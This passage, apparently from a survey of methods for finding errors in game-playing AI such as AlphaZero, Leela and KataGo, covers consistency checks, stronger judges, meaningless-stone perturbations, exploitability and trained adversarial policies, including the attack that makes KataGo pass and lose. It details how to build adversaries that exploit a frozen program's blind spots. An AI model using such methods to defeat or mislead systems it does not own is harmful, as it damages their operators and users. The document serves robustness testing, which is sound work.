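D is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose a position has one winning and one losing move, and all the visits go to the winning one. If the values are correct (+1 and −1), ρ gives the winning move 88% and D is 0.13. If they are swapped, ρ gives it 12% and D is 2.13.

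The example also shows a flaw in the measure. D is above zero even when policy and value are both perfect, because values between −1 and +1 cannot make ρ very uneven. With one winning move and six losing ones, perfect outputs give a D of 0.59. D is therefore better for comparing programs on the same positions than for judging a single program.

In tic-tac-toe, Grupen and colleagues could compare AlphaZero's values with the true result of every position. The program played optimally against a perfect opponent, but about 4% of its values had a squared error above 3, out of a maximum of 4. In one position, the policy chose a winning move while the value predicted a loss. The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training.

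Search hid these weaknesses. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, reports that the policy did not play optimally without search. A tester who looked only at full-game results would have found nothing wrong with either output.

In 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, Grupen and colleagues forced AlphaZero to play the move it considered least likely, which took games into neglected positions. After 100,000 games of each, they had collected the following endgame positions with a squared value error above 1:

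| Game | Positions | Average squared error | Average D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.41 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 0.975 |

Grupen and colleagues then changed AlphaZero's training in two ways. The program sometimes chose moves by value alone, and it also learned from rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copies of positions, using the copy whose value differed most from the original's. On the collected positions, the new version reduced the average error by 45–55% and D by 56–76%. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the researchers had selected the positions for errors made by the original AlphaZero, not by the new version.

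Greater accuracy also does not always bring closer agreement. When AlphaZero's tic-tac-toe training games started from random positions, its values became nearly perfect, but its average D was higher than with ordinary training. Part of the difference may come from the flaw in the measure, since accurate values do not bring D to zero.

### Errors that pass the checks

These checks miss an error if the program repeats it in both positions. Even a program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four of the checks on Leela. Systematic errors are especially likely to be missed, because the transformations usually preserve the feature that causes them. If a Go program misjudges a surrounded group, it may well misjudge the same group on the rotated board.

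Making a network consistent is also much easier than making it correct. For a game whose board has eight equivalent orientations, a developer can evaluate all eight and use the average:

average value = [v(g₁x) + v(g₂x) + … + v(g₈x)] / 8

Here g₁x to g₈x are the eight orientations of position x. Every orientation now gets exactly the same value, but the average can be just as wrong as the separate values were. Similarly, Martin and colleagues expected that making the modified Stockfish's move order independent of reflection would take more computing time without improving its play.

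Consistency can still correlate with accuracy in programs that nobody has trained or modified to pass these checks. *Beyond Accuracy* applied several of the checks to six language models from 2025 that evaluated chess positions. All six failed the check with rotated boards. On the other checks, ranking the models by consistency gave almost the same order as ranking them by agreement with Stockfish, except that GPT-5.1 was the most consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most accurate.

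Proving that a program is consistent everywhere is far harder than finding a counterexample, because a proof has to cover every pair of related positions, and there are too many to test. A tester could try to analyze the network's formula instead, but Fluri and colleagues point out that verifying even simple properties of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Tree search makes the task harder still, because the evaluation then depends on many network outputs and on the order in which the search obtains them.

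A program can fail this check and still choose a good move, because its choice depends mainly on how the values compare with each other. Suppose the values after three possible moves are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and rotating the board lowers them all by 0.5. The evaluations fail the check badly, but the first move is still the best by the same margin. A much smaller change can matter more when two moves have close values, as in the queen endgame where Leela valued a drawing move slightly above the winning one and chose the draw.

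## Testing unusual positions with a stronger judge

Consistency checks miss an error that a program repeats in related positions. A tester can catch some of these errors by comparing the program's answer in a single position with that of a more reliable judge. No oracle covers most chess middlegames or a full Go board, so the judge can also be wrong. The procedure is:

1. Choose or construct a position unlike those that self-play usually reaches.
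2. Record the program's move and value with its normal number of visits.
3. Get the judge's answer for the same position.
4. If the answers differ by more than a set margin, play out both moves to see which one holds up.

The judge can be the same program with far more visits, a program of a different design, or a human proof.

### How a judge can be wrong

Suppose a tester compares the program's and the judge's answers about who wins in 1,000 positions. The program is wrong in 20 of them, and the judge is wrong in 17, including 12 of the same 20. The tester sees 13 disagreements, eight where the program is wrong and five where the judge is. Playing out the moves in those 13 positions may reveal the judge's five errors. It cannot reveal the 12 shared errors, because the program and the judge agree in those positions.

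The same program with more visits is the easiest judge to obtain, but also the most likely to share the errors being tested for, because every visit uses the same network. In one of the Go endgame problems, KataGo had not found the only winning move after more than 200,000 visits. A program's answer can also change again as it searches deeper. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) tracked Stockfish's evaluations of starting positions in Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The large advantages Stockfish reported at a depth of 10 plies mostly disappeared in deeper searches, and the position it rated highest at depth 30 was not among the leaders at shallow depths.

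A different program is a better judge if it learned or searches differently from the program being tested. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used KataGo to count the errors of professionals and other Go programs, and warns that this may favour programs built like KataGo. A program with a safe lead often gives up points to simplify the game, so the study counted a loss of three points as an error only while each side still had at least a 10% chance of winning.

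A human proof does not depend on any network, but published solutions can be incomplete. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checked a classic problem book by the Go master Cho Chikun using a solver that proves whether a group can live. The solver works out which part of the board the proof depends on and skips opposing moves outside it. It solved 83 of 106 problems within five minutes each. For one problem, the book gives only one correct first move, but the solver proved that another also works. A tester relying on the book would have counted that other move as an error.

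The proofs also exposed errors in the solver's own network. Two of the problems involve a rare tactic, ishinoshita, in which a player lets the opponent capture some stones and then makes a capture by playing in the space they leave. In each problem, the network gave the losing side a value of 0.99 at an early stage, though in one of them the search eventually lowered it to −0.95. Shih and colleagues suspect that the network saw too few examples of the pattern in training, which is a familiar cause of such errors. The network was small and trained only on the kind of problem the solver handles, so its errors are weak evidence about KataGo.

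Testers can also use a judge to find candidate positions automatically. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) looks for positions where a shallow and a deep search by the same engine give different evaluations. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the depth at which Stockfish first finds the best move, and also requires that move to be clearly better than the second best. For a tester, this requirement would prevent false alarms in positions with several good moves.

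### Adding meaningless stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, made unusual Go positions by adding one or two stones to positions from recorded games. The stones had to be meaningless, so in practice they lay inside territory that already belonged to one player and changed nothing. If the program then chose a losing move, a human could compare the two boards and recognise the error.

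The judge was KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits. Let V be the judge's estimate of the chance of winning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and v the estimate of the program under test. For an original position s and a changed position s′, the test for a wrong value had three conditions:

- The added stones don't matter: |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1. Each stone also had to be worth no more than a pass, within the same margin.
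- The program is right about the original: |v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15.
- The program is wrong about the changed position: |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5.

To identify wrong moves, Lan and colleagues compared the judge's evaluations before and after the program's chosen move. The move had to lose at least 0.5 on the changed board. The original move also had to remain good on the changed board, and the new move had to be bad on the original board.

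The added stones might mislead the judge too, especially when the program under test is also KataGo. Lan and colleagues therefore had the judge search the changed position twice, once as usual and once after playing the move it had rated best in the original position. They kept the evaluation that was higher for the player to move. With this hint, the judge did not have to find the move again, even if its policy now rated it as improbable.

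Each game gave about 600,000 changed positions, too many to check with 800 visits apiece. Two shortcuts made the search practical. Lan and colleagues worked backwards from the end of each game, because a stone that would gain something late in the game would usually also have gained something earlier. Once a point failed the test for meaningless stones, they did not test it again in earlier positions. They also derived a cheap filter from the conditions above:

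|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The left side needs no new search by the judge. If the judge rates the original at 0.9 and the program rates the changed position at 0.7, the gap is only 0.2, so the position cannot meet the conditions. This filter removed more than 99% of candidates. The whole method was usually over 100 times as fast as checking everything.

Lan and colleagues first tested four programs without search, on 99 games between programs, between professionals, and between programs and professionals. Leela Zero is a Go program related to Leela Chess Zero, and CGI comes from researchers in Taiwan. The table gives the share of games in which the method found at least one error. The method tried two stones when one did not reveal an error.

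| Program | Wrong value, one stone | Wrong value, two stones | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 87% | 96% |

KataGo, by far the strongest of the four, was the hardest to trick into a wrong move, but its value was no more reliable than the others'. With search, Lan and colleagues tested only KataGo, on 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero:

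| Visits | Wrong value, one stone | Wrong value, two stones | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

In one example, Black could kill a large white group by playing at E1, and KataGo did so on the original board with 50 visits. With two meaningless stones added, it instead played E11 to save four black stones. The policy gave E1 such a low probability that 50 visits were too few to show how good it was.

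According to the paper's abstract, KataGo played a losing move in 58% of these games, but the paper's table gives 58% for wrong values and 68% for wrong moves. With 19 games, the Clopper-Pearson interval for 68% runs from 43% to 87%, so the difference hardly matters. More importantly, these are shares of games, and one bad position among hundreds of thousands was enough for a game to count. With 50 visits, the method found roughly one bad position per 100,000 tried. The steep drop between 25 and 50 visits also suggests that errors would be much rarer with the hundreds or thousands of visits KataGo uses in serious play.

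The method also worked in NoGo, a relative of Go in which capturing is illegal. It found wrong moves in 10 of 20 games when the program played without search. A traditional search program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the network could verify the mistakes.

Three amateur Go players then examined 100 of the Go examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and agreed on the rest after discussion. They could confirm all the wrong moves by programs without search, but only 70% of those by programs with search. For the other 30%, the evidence is KataGo's evaluation, and its network may make the same error.

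### Would the program ever get there?

Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic because KataGo's network also receives the most recent moves. The added stones count as the latest moves, so the history implies that KataGo chose a pointless move on its previous turn. If only the opponent's stone is new, the history implies that KataGo passed. They add that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

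Lan and colleagues' results support part of this objection. They noticed that KataGo often went wrong because it relied too much on the last move. When they gave it a history that ended with a real move from the game, it chose correctly in the E1 example even without search. They then averaged the policy over two orders of the recent moves, the actual one and one that ended with earlier moves from the game. This reduced the share of games with a wrong move from 84% to 58% for one stone, and from 100% to 89% for two. The misleading history therefore explains some of the errors. It may explain more than this reduction, because half of the average still came from the actual order.

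The objection is right about attacks in real games. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found. But a move can be a mistake even if the program would never have reached the position by itself. Apart from the ban on repetition, the true result depends only on the board and the player to move, so a pointless earlier move does not change which moves win now.

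Such histories also occur in ordinary use, because people use KataGo to analyse their own games, which contain many moves it would not have chosen. Lan and colleagues included amateur games from an online Go server in one experiment and found similar error rates. A tester can remove the effect of history by supplying only the board, provided the network has learned to handle missing history.

Wang and colleagues built a position that would not arise in a real game. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two columns, Black connects them at once; otherwise, Black connects any two that are still apart. White can never stop the columns from connecting, and together they surround and capture a large white group. This argument proves that Black wins, so the test does not rely on a judge that could share the network's errors. When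 KataGo played itself from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo fails because the task is long and a single missed connection loses the game.

### Plaskett's puzzle

Chess composers have long produced positions with a surprising solution and a proof that it works. In 1970, the Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created one that became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White seems to be losing but can force mate with a knight check on f6, followed two moves later by a bishop check that sacrifices the knight. The original position contained an error that let Black escape the mate, although White still won. Moving one black knight corrects the error.

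Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave the corrected puzzle to Leela Chess Zero. After 60 million visits, Leela had not found the mate. It had spent 92.5% of its visits on positions after a knight capture on e3 and only 7.4% on positions after the winning knight check. The policy had assigned 15.8% to the capture and 7.4% to the check. The check gains nothing visible until the search reaches the mate, so Leela's value estimates did not correct the policy's preference.

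When Maharaj and colleagues played the check for Leela, it found the mate after 5.5 million visits. In the original search, the check received 7.4% of the visits, or about 4.4 million, so Leela may have been close to the solution. At the same share, the check would have reached 5.5 million visits after a total of about 74 million. This estimate is rough, and the published data are not entirely consistent. The list of Leela's five best moves omits the capture on e3, although Leela normally plays the move with the most visits.

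Stockfish 14 solved the corrected puzzle in 24 minutes, at a nominal depth of 37 plies. Maharaj and colleagues calculated that Leela had received 34 times as much computing power. Stockfish is a useful judge for Leela because it searches more moves and relies less on an initial guess about which are good. It still had trouble with the sacrifice, probably because it initially searches moves that lose material less deeply. In the original version, Stockfish at depth 30 evaluated the position as winning for Black and did not rank the correct move among its top five. A tester who stopped there would have seen two very different programs agree on a wrong answer.

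### A varied team of players

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on two sets of positions that chess players had collected or composed to defeat engines. The Challenge set contains puzzles that require several correct moves in a row. The Penrose set, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, consists mostly of fortresses, positions in which a player with much less material can draw because the opponent cannot break through.

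With a million visits per position, AlphaZero solved 11.8% of the Challenge set and 3.6% of the Penrose set. Zahavy and colleagues then let it start self-play games from these positions, without giving it the solutions, and its scores rose to 76.5% and 96.2%. They describe the Challenge set as 15 puzzles, but the percentages correspond to 2 and 13 out of 17, so one puzzle changes the score by about 6 percentage points.

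Training on some Penrose positions helped AlphaZero solve similar ones. After training on a random part of the set, it solved 88% of the rest. But when it trained on one position and was tested on a different one, its solve rate was only 12%. Its remaining errors on the Challenge set came partly from too little exploration. Starting games from later positions in the puzzles raised the score to 88%, and choosing moves more randomly in self-play raised it to 94%.

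The value estimates revealed errors that the moves alone would not have shown. In one Penrose position, White had only two legal moves and both drew, so AlphaZero could not choose wrongly. But its network predicted a win for White until the search corrected this to a draw. In the original Penrose position, some king moves draw and all other moves lose. AlphaZero's policy rated all of these moves about equally, and the network predicted a win for White, while the search predicted a loss. Hedinn Steingrimsson, a grandmaster whose work Zahavy and colleagues discuss, also found that Leela sometimes played the right move in a fortress without evaluating the position correctly.

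Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of up to ten players in place of a single AlphaZero. The players shared one network, which took an extra input identifying the player. During training, every player except player 0 received a bonus for placing its pieces differently from its most similar teammate. The team trained on as many games in total as the single AlphaZero.

At test time, every player searched the position and a rule chose one answer, usually by comparing the players' values. On 200 hard puzzles from a computer chess forum, with 100 million visits each, the team solved 9.2% more puzzles than player 0 alone using this rule. At least one member of the team found the solution to 15.8% more puzzles than player 0. The rule therefore often rejected a correct answer, because a player that misjudges a position can be just as confident as one that judges it correctly.

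A team of players can still help a tester choose which positions to check. If two players disagree sharply about who is winning, at least one of them is wrong, so the tester can reserve the slower judges for those positions. But the players share most of their parameters and learn from the same training run, so they may also agree and both be wrong.

### When people and programs correct each other

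For problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, neither people nor programs were fully reliable judges. Human analysts had found a best line in which Black won by three points. After a week of training on the problem, KataGo suggested new moves and estimated that White would win by two points, or at least by one. According to Jane Street, KataGo also found apparent mistakes in some side variations of the human analysis. Its evaluations were still far off in a few lines, and it settled on some moves only after tens of thousands of search visits.

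The analysts then found errors in KataGo's play. *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021), on Igo Hatsuyôron 120, describes how one analyst played a known sequence in a different order, which the specially trained network had rarely seen. In a series of self-play games from the resulting position, about half contained mistakes, and games with more visits did not have fewer mistakes. The analysts had to find the mistakes by hand, as they had before any program could help. Adding these games to the training data greatly improved the next network's play but did not remove every error.

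### Errors found in play

Some errors come to light only because an opponent happens to reach a position that exposes them. In March 2016, AlphaGo won the first three games of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the fourth, it held a strong position until Lee played a brilliant move 78. AlphaGo answered with a mistake and resigned after 180 moves, as American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote in posts reproduced by us-patent.info that AlphaGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that this estimate dropped sharply only around move 87.

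The rest of the game served as the judge here. The same value network detected the problem after about eight more moves, much as Leela found Plaskett's mate once it was given the first move. But DeepMind needed Lee's play to reach the position. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, told reporters that it was "hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone", according to beSUCCESS.

Ladders are a much simpler case. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group, and the other has only one way to escape each time. The pattern moves diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured, or reaches a friendly stone and escapes. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but Wang and colleagues report that many kinds of Go programs misjudge them, sometimes even with thousands of visits. Each visit adds at most one position to the search tree, so reading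 a 40-move ladder takes at least 40 visits along a single line, and the search also uses visits on other lines.

ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders. To test whether Go networks recognise them, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) collected 1,655,000 ladders from online games, half of which ended in escape. The experiment kept each trained network fixed and trained only a small additional output to predict whether the chased group would escape. The results confirmed that AlphaZero-style networks struggle to recognise ladders fully.

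KataGo's developers dealt with most ladders by adding a conventional ladder-reading routine and feeding its results to the network. They also give the network each group's number of liberties, because programs had sometimes missed that a very large group was about to be captured. These routines are reliable for narrow problems, but a tactic that combines a ladder with other threats can still cause errors.

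A user, sunshower, found such an error by playing KataGo against Leela Zero. *KataGo Ladder Blindness* reports that KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network still chose a losing move after more than 500,000 visits, because it misread a ladder several moves later. An older KataGo network handled the position without difficulty. KataGo's developer replied that the newer network was misreading a deep tactic and that he would see whether the position could be a useful training example. The older network would have been the better judge of this position, although it had trained for less time.

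The developers have added other difficult positions by hand, including many variations of an opening called the flying dagger and, later, examples of cyclic groups. Some of these positions come with a hint, a move that might be unexpectedly good, according to KataGo's notes on its experimental networks. The program must search that move more deeply during self-play, which gives it a chance to learn the move's value without being told that it is correct. This training continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*.

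New errors still turn up on small boards. In February 2026, KataGo's opening books for 9 × 9 Go grew by around 70%. The additional analysis fixed various blind spots and changed the evaluation of some lines from a draw to a win or a loss, or the reverse. The earlier books had also come from extensive KataGo analysis, so these changes are direct evidence that a deep search by a strong program can be wrong.

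### Removing legal moves

Kujur (May 2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, made positions unusual in a more drastic way, by removing some of the legal moves available to programs that had learned small games by self-play. A second program learned which removals would do the most damage, while the original program continued to train without the removed moves.

In the largest of several simplified poker games, the victim normally lost 0.09 per hand. It lost 0.63 when moves were removed at random and 3.00 when the second program chose which moves to remove. The effect also appeared in a board game in which one player tries to reach a goal and the other tries to intercept that player. The victim's average reward fell from 0.70 to 0.04 with random removals and to −0.58 when the second program chose them.

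These losses are not evidence of mistakes. Kujur points out that removing moves changes the game tree, so the true result can change. If a chess player is forbidden to recapture a queen, even perfect play may lose. To find an error in the new game, a tester would have to compare the victim's play with the best possible play under the same restrictions. Lan and colleagues add stones without changing the rules, and their judge checks that the correct result stays the same.

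One of Kujur's results does point to an error. In a game about collecting resources, always removing the victim's upward move improved the victim's average result by 0.32. Losing an option can never improve the result a perfect player can guarantee, because that player could have left the option unused. So unless the gain was due to chance, at least one of the two players was making mistakes.

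## Training an opponent to make the program lose

To find errors by training an opponent, a tester freezes the program under test, called the victim, and trains a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. If the adversary learns to win regularly, its games contain errors that the victim makes in legal play from the first move. These errors can occur in kinds of position that no one has thought to test. A tester who constructs unusual positions, by contrast, can only find errors in kinds of position that someone has thought of, and the victim might never reach those positions in a game.

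### Exploitability

A best response to a player is an opponent that gets the highest possible average result against that player. Exploitability is how much the best response gains beyond the true result of the game:

exploitability(π) = max u(σ, π) − v

Here π is the player being tested, u(σ, π) is the average result that an opponent σ gets against π, and the maximum runs over all possible opponents. The last term, v, is the opponent's result when both sides play perfectly.

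In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Perfect play picks each option a third of the time, and v is 0. Suppose a player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each:

| Opponent always plays | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
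| Scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every time, so this player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always picks rock has an exploitability of 1.

Now suppose the tester doesn't know the best response and tries an opponent that picks rock or paper at random. This opponent gains 0.125 on average. The best response gains at least as much as any other opponent, so the exploitability is at least 0.125. An opponent that always plays scissors loses on average, but that isn't evidence that the player is safe, because the player's exploitability doesn't depend on which opponent the tester tries.

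Rock-paper-scissors players lose by being predictable. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so a completely predictable player that never made a mistake would still have an exploitability of 0. Any exploitability above 0 in these games therefore comes from mistakes.

A win rate in Go converts into a lower bound as follows. Suppose an adversary plays each colour in half of its games and wins a share w of them. Without ties, its average result is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. Perfect play from the empty board always wins for the same colour, so v averages 0 over the two colours, and

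exploitability ≥ 2w − 1

If the opponent wins 90% of its games, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. A win rate of 50% or less gives no useful bound, because even a perfect victim could lose every game in which it had the losing colour.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures a program's weakness by the win rate of the opponent trained against it. It recommends testing every program with the same learning algorithm and settings, because the win rate depends on both how well the opponent learns and how weak the program is.

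### Best responses in poker

Poker researchers have tried to measure exploitability directly, because many poker programs aim to approximate perfect play. An exact calculation has to cover the whole game, so it is feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, but not for Go or the no-limit version of hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶⁰.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) uses an approximation called local best response. The adversary is given the victim's strategy and uses it to calculate how likely the victim is to hold each possible combination of cards. It then looks a short way ahead and estimates the outcome of the rest of the hand with a simple rule, such as assuming that nobody bets again.

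This crude opponent beat every program tested by more than 3.18 big blinds a hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A player who always folded would lose only 0.75 big blinds a hand on average. The programs had done well in competitions, but those results were a poor guide to exploitability, since the least exploitable program had lost its match against Slumbot, another entrant.

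The bound also depended heavily on the adversary's settings. With 56 bet sizes to choose from, local best response won 0.763 big blinds a hand from Slumbot when it could bet in every round. When it had to check or call for the first two rounds, it won 3.763, about five times as much. Removing options cannot help a true best response, but it helped here because the method tends to place large bets too early, before it can use information from later in the hand.

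### Robots that win by falling over

An adversary can be trained without a hand-written rule for estimating the rest of the game. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) treated a frozen victim as part of the environment. After each action by the adversary, the rules and the victim's fixed behaviour determine what happens next. This turns the two-player game into a single-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can tackle.

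The victims were simulated robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed. It fell to the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet it won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

Gleave and colleagues then tested a masked runner, which received a fixed, typical position in place of the blocker's actual one:

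| Runner | Loses to normal blocker | Loses to adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

A runner that could not see its opponent did worse against a normal blocker but rarely lost to the adversary. The adversary therefore won by influencing what the runner saw, with little physical interference. Blockers that moved randomly or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

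These results also form a loop. The adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary. The results are non-transitive, which means that no ranking from strongest to weakest can account for them, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The method worked less well when the same kind of robot played sumo, where a player who falls over loses. The adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, a smaller share than a normal opponent did. Those two victims may have been sturdier, or the adversary's training may have missed their weaknesses.

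### A learned best response to AlphaZero

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) combined a trained adversary with tree search. On the victim's turns, the search uses the victim's own policy to choose moves. In games with hidden cards, it also samples the victim's hand from the exact distribution implied by the victim's earlier actions.

The first tests of the method used games small enough for exploitability to be computed exactly. Against players that only roughly approximated perfect play, it recovered 94.9% to 99.9% of the true exploitability. Without any poker-specific rules, it also won 1.259 big blinds a hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. This was more than local best response had won when it was free to bet in every round, but much less than it had won when it was barred from betting in some rounds. A method that is nearly exact in small games can therefore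 miss much of the exploitability in a large one.

In Go, the victims were two versions of AlphaZero that used 800 visits a move and differed in how their value functions were trained. The stronger version beat the other in about 77% of their games, but adversaries won roughly 40% of games against it and 20% against the weaker one. Timbers and colleagues point out that choosing a version by match record would therefore have selected the more exploitable one.

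These win rates were low because of how the adversaries were trained. When Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary first against AlphaZero with a single visit and then against 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published curve as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. By the formula above, those figures give lower bounds of 0.8 and 0.3, while the original 20% and 40% gave none. The original results are therefore also weak evidence about which version of AlphaZero was more exploitable.

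This AlphaZero had never played a human or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly, through chains of other programs. Their estimates ranged from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly above the best human.

### How Wang and colleagues trained their adversary

KataGo was a harder target, because its playing strength with search was beyond dispute. Wang and colleagues used the following procedure:

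1. Freeze the victim.
2. Give the adversary a small network with random parameters.
3. Have the adversary play the victim, and train it only on positions where it is the adversary's turn. Training on the victim's moves would teach it to imitate the victim.
4. Choose the adversary's moves with a tree search that takes the victim's replies from the victim's policy.
5. Once the adversary's win rate passes a threshold, replace the victim with a stronger one.

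Step 4 lets the adversary find traps that only this victim would fall into. In an invented example, a trap fails against one reply and wins against another, and the victim's policy gives the losing reply a probability of 80%. An ordinary tree search soon concentrates on the reply that refutes the trap, so the trap's average value falls towards −1. The adversary's search draws replies from the victim's policy, so it samples the refutation on only 20% of visits and values the trap at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. On the adversary's own turns, the search uses the usual PUCT rule. When it counts visits, it ignores positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there.

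This model is accurate for a victim that plays without search, but a victim that searches will avoid some traps that its policy alone would miss. Wang and colleagues also built a recursive version, which runs the victim's whole search each time the adversary's search reaches the victim's turn. It is far more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so they trained with the non-recursive version.

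Step 5 is necessary because a random network loses every game against a strong one and learns little from losing. KataGo's developers publish earlier versions of the network, called checkpoints, so the adversary could begin against a weak one. In the longer of two main training runs, the adversary faced 11 successive checkpoints without search. It then faced the last of these, the 2022 KataGo network, with 2 visits a move, then 4, and so on up to 131,072. The adversary advanced when it won 50% of its games in the early stages and 75% in the later ones. KataGo's extra outputs, such as the prediction of which player will own each point, also gave the adversary something to learn from lost games.

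The adversary used 600 visits per move, and its network needed about 1/48 as much computation per evaluation as KataGo's. This makes it unlikely that the adversary could win simply by calculating more.

### What access the method needs

Gleave and colleagues needed only to play against the victim and see its actions. For their search, Wang and colleagues also had to query the victim's policy in positions that had not occurred in the game, but they did not need its parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program such as KataGo can do this, and a developer testing their own program always can.

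An attacker without such access can train against one program and hope that another makes the same error. Wang and colleagues' second adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it played other programs. It still won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs searched enough to be superhuman, and even top players almost never beat them. But a tester could not have reliably estimated from these low rates how often an adversary trained specifically against either program could win.

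### The passing attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 KataGo network playing without search. Without search, the network is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train the KataGo network.

The adversary secured a corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo received no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stones, while the adversary received points for its corner.

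In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its final move, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% in every game, and its predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points. It was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's own network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network was capable of making these predictions.

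Many Go players objected that this was a scoring trick. In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs*, one commenter argued that KataGo would have won under the rules humans use, and that its makers had probably built it to play by those rules. The commenter later added that the situation was less clear-cut than it first seemed.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was configured to use. KataGo's optional settings that make it pass more readily for human opponents were off. The network receives the rules as an input, so it had the information it needed to play differently under different rules. KataGo's creator estimated that this exact rule set made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10–20% together with rule sets that differ only in details irrelevant to the attack, such as the ko rule. No other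 rule set was more common.

The reply is convincing on whether the pass is a mistake. The rules determine the result of a game, so a pass that turns a win into a loss is a mistake, even if two humans would have agreed on a different score. But the objection is also valid, because the error reveals little about KataGo's understanding of ordinary positions. The error is also easy to correct by having KataGo search more. When the adversary used the search that takes less computation, its win rate fell to 15% once KataGo used 8 visits a move. The recursive search raised that rate to 88%, but it won only 8% of games when KataGo used 16 visits.

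The error was not very hard to find either. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that needed no training, including one that played random moves near the edge of the board. Playing White, this program won 45% of its games against the 2022 KataGo network without search, often because of komi. It won every game against an older KataGo checkpoint. None of the simple programs did well once KataGo had at least 4 visits per move.

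### Blocking the pass and finding the cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues next barred KataGo from passing until it had no legal moves left outside territory that was certain to be safe. The rule made KataGo only slightly weaker. It won 461 of 1,000 games against the ordinary version when both used 2,048 visits. The passing adversary lost every game against the modified KataGo. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they added the rule to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack.

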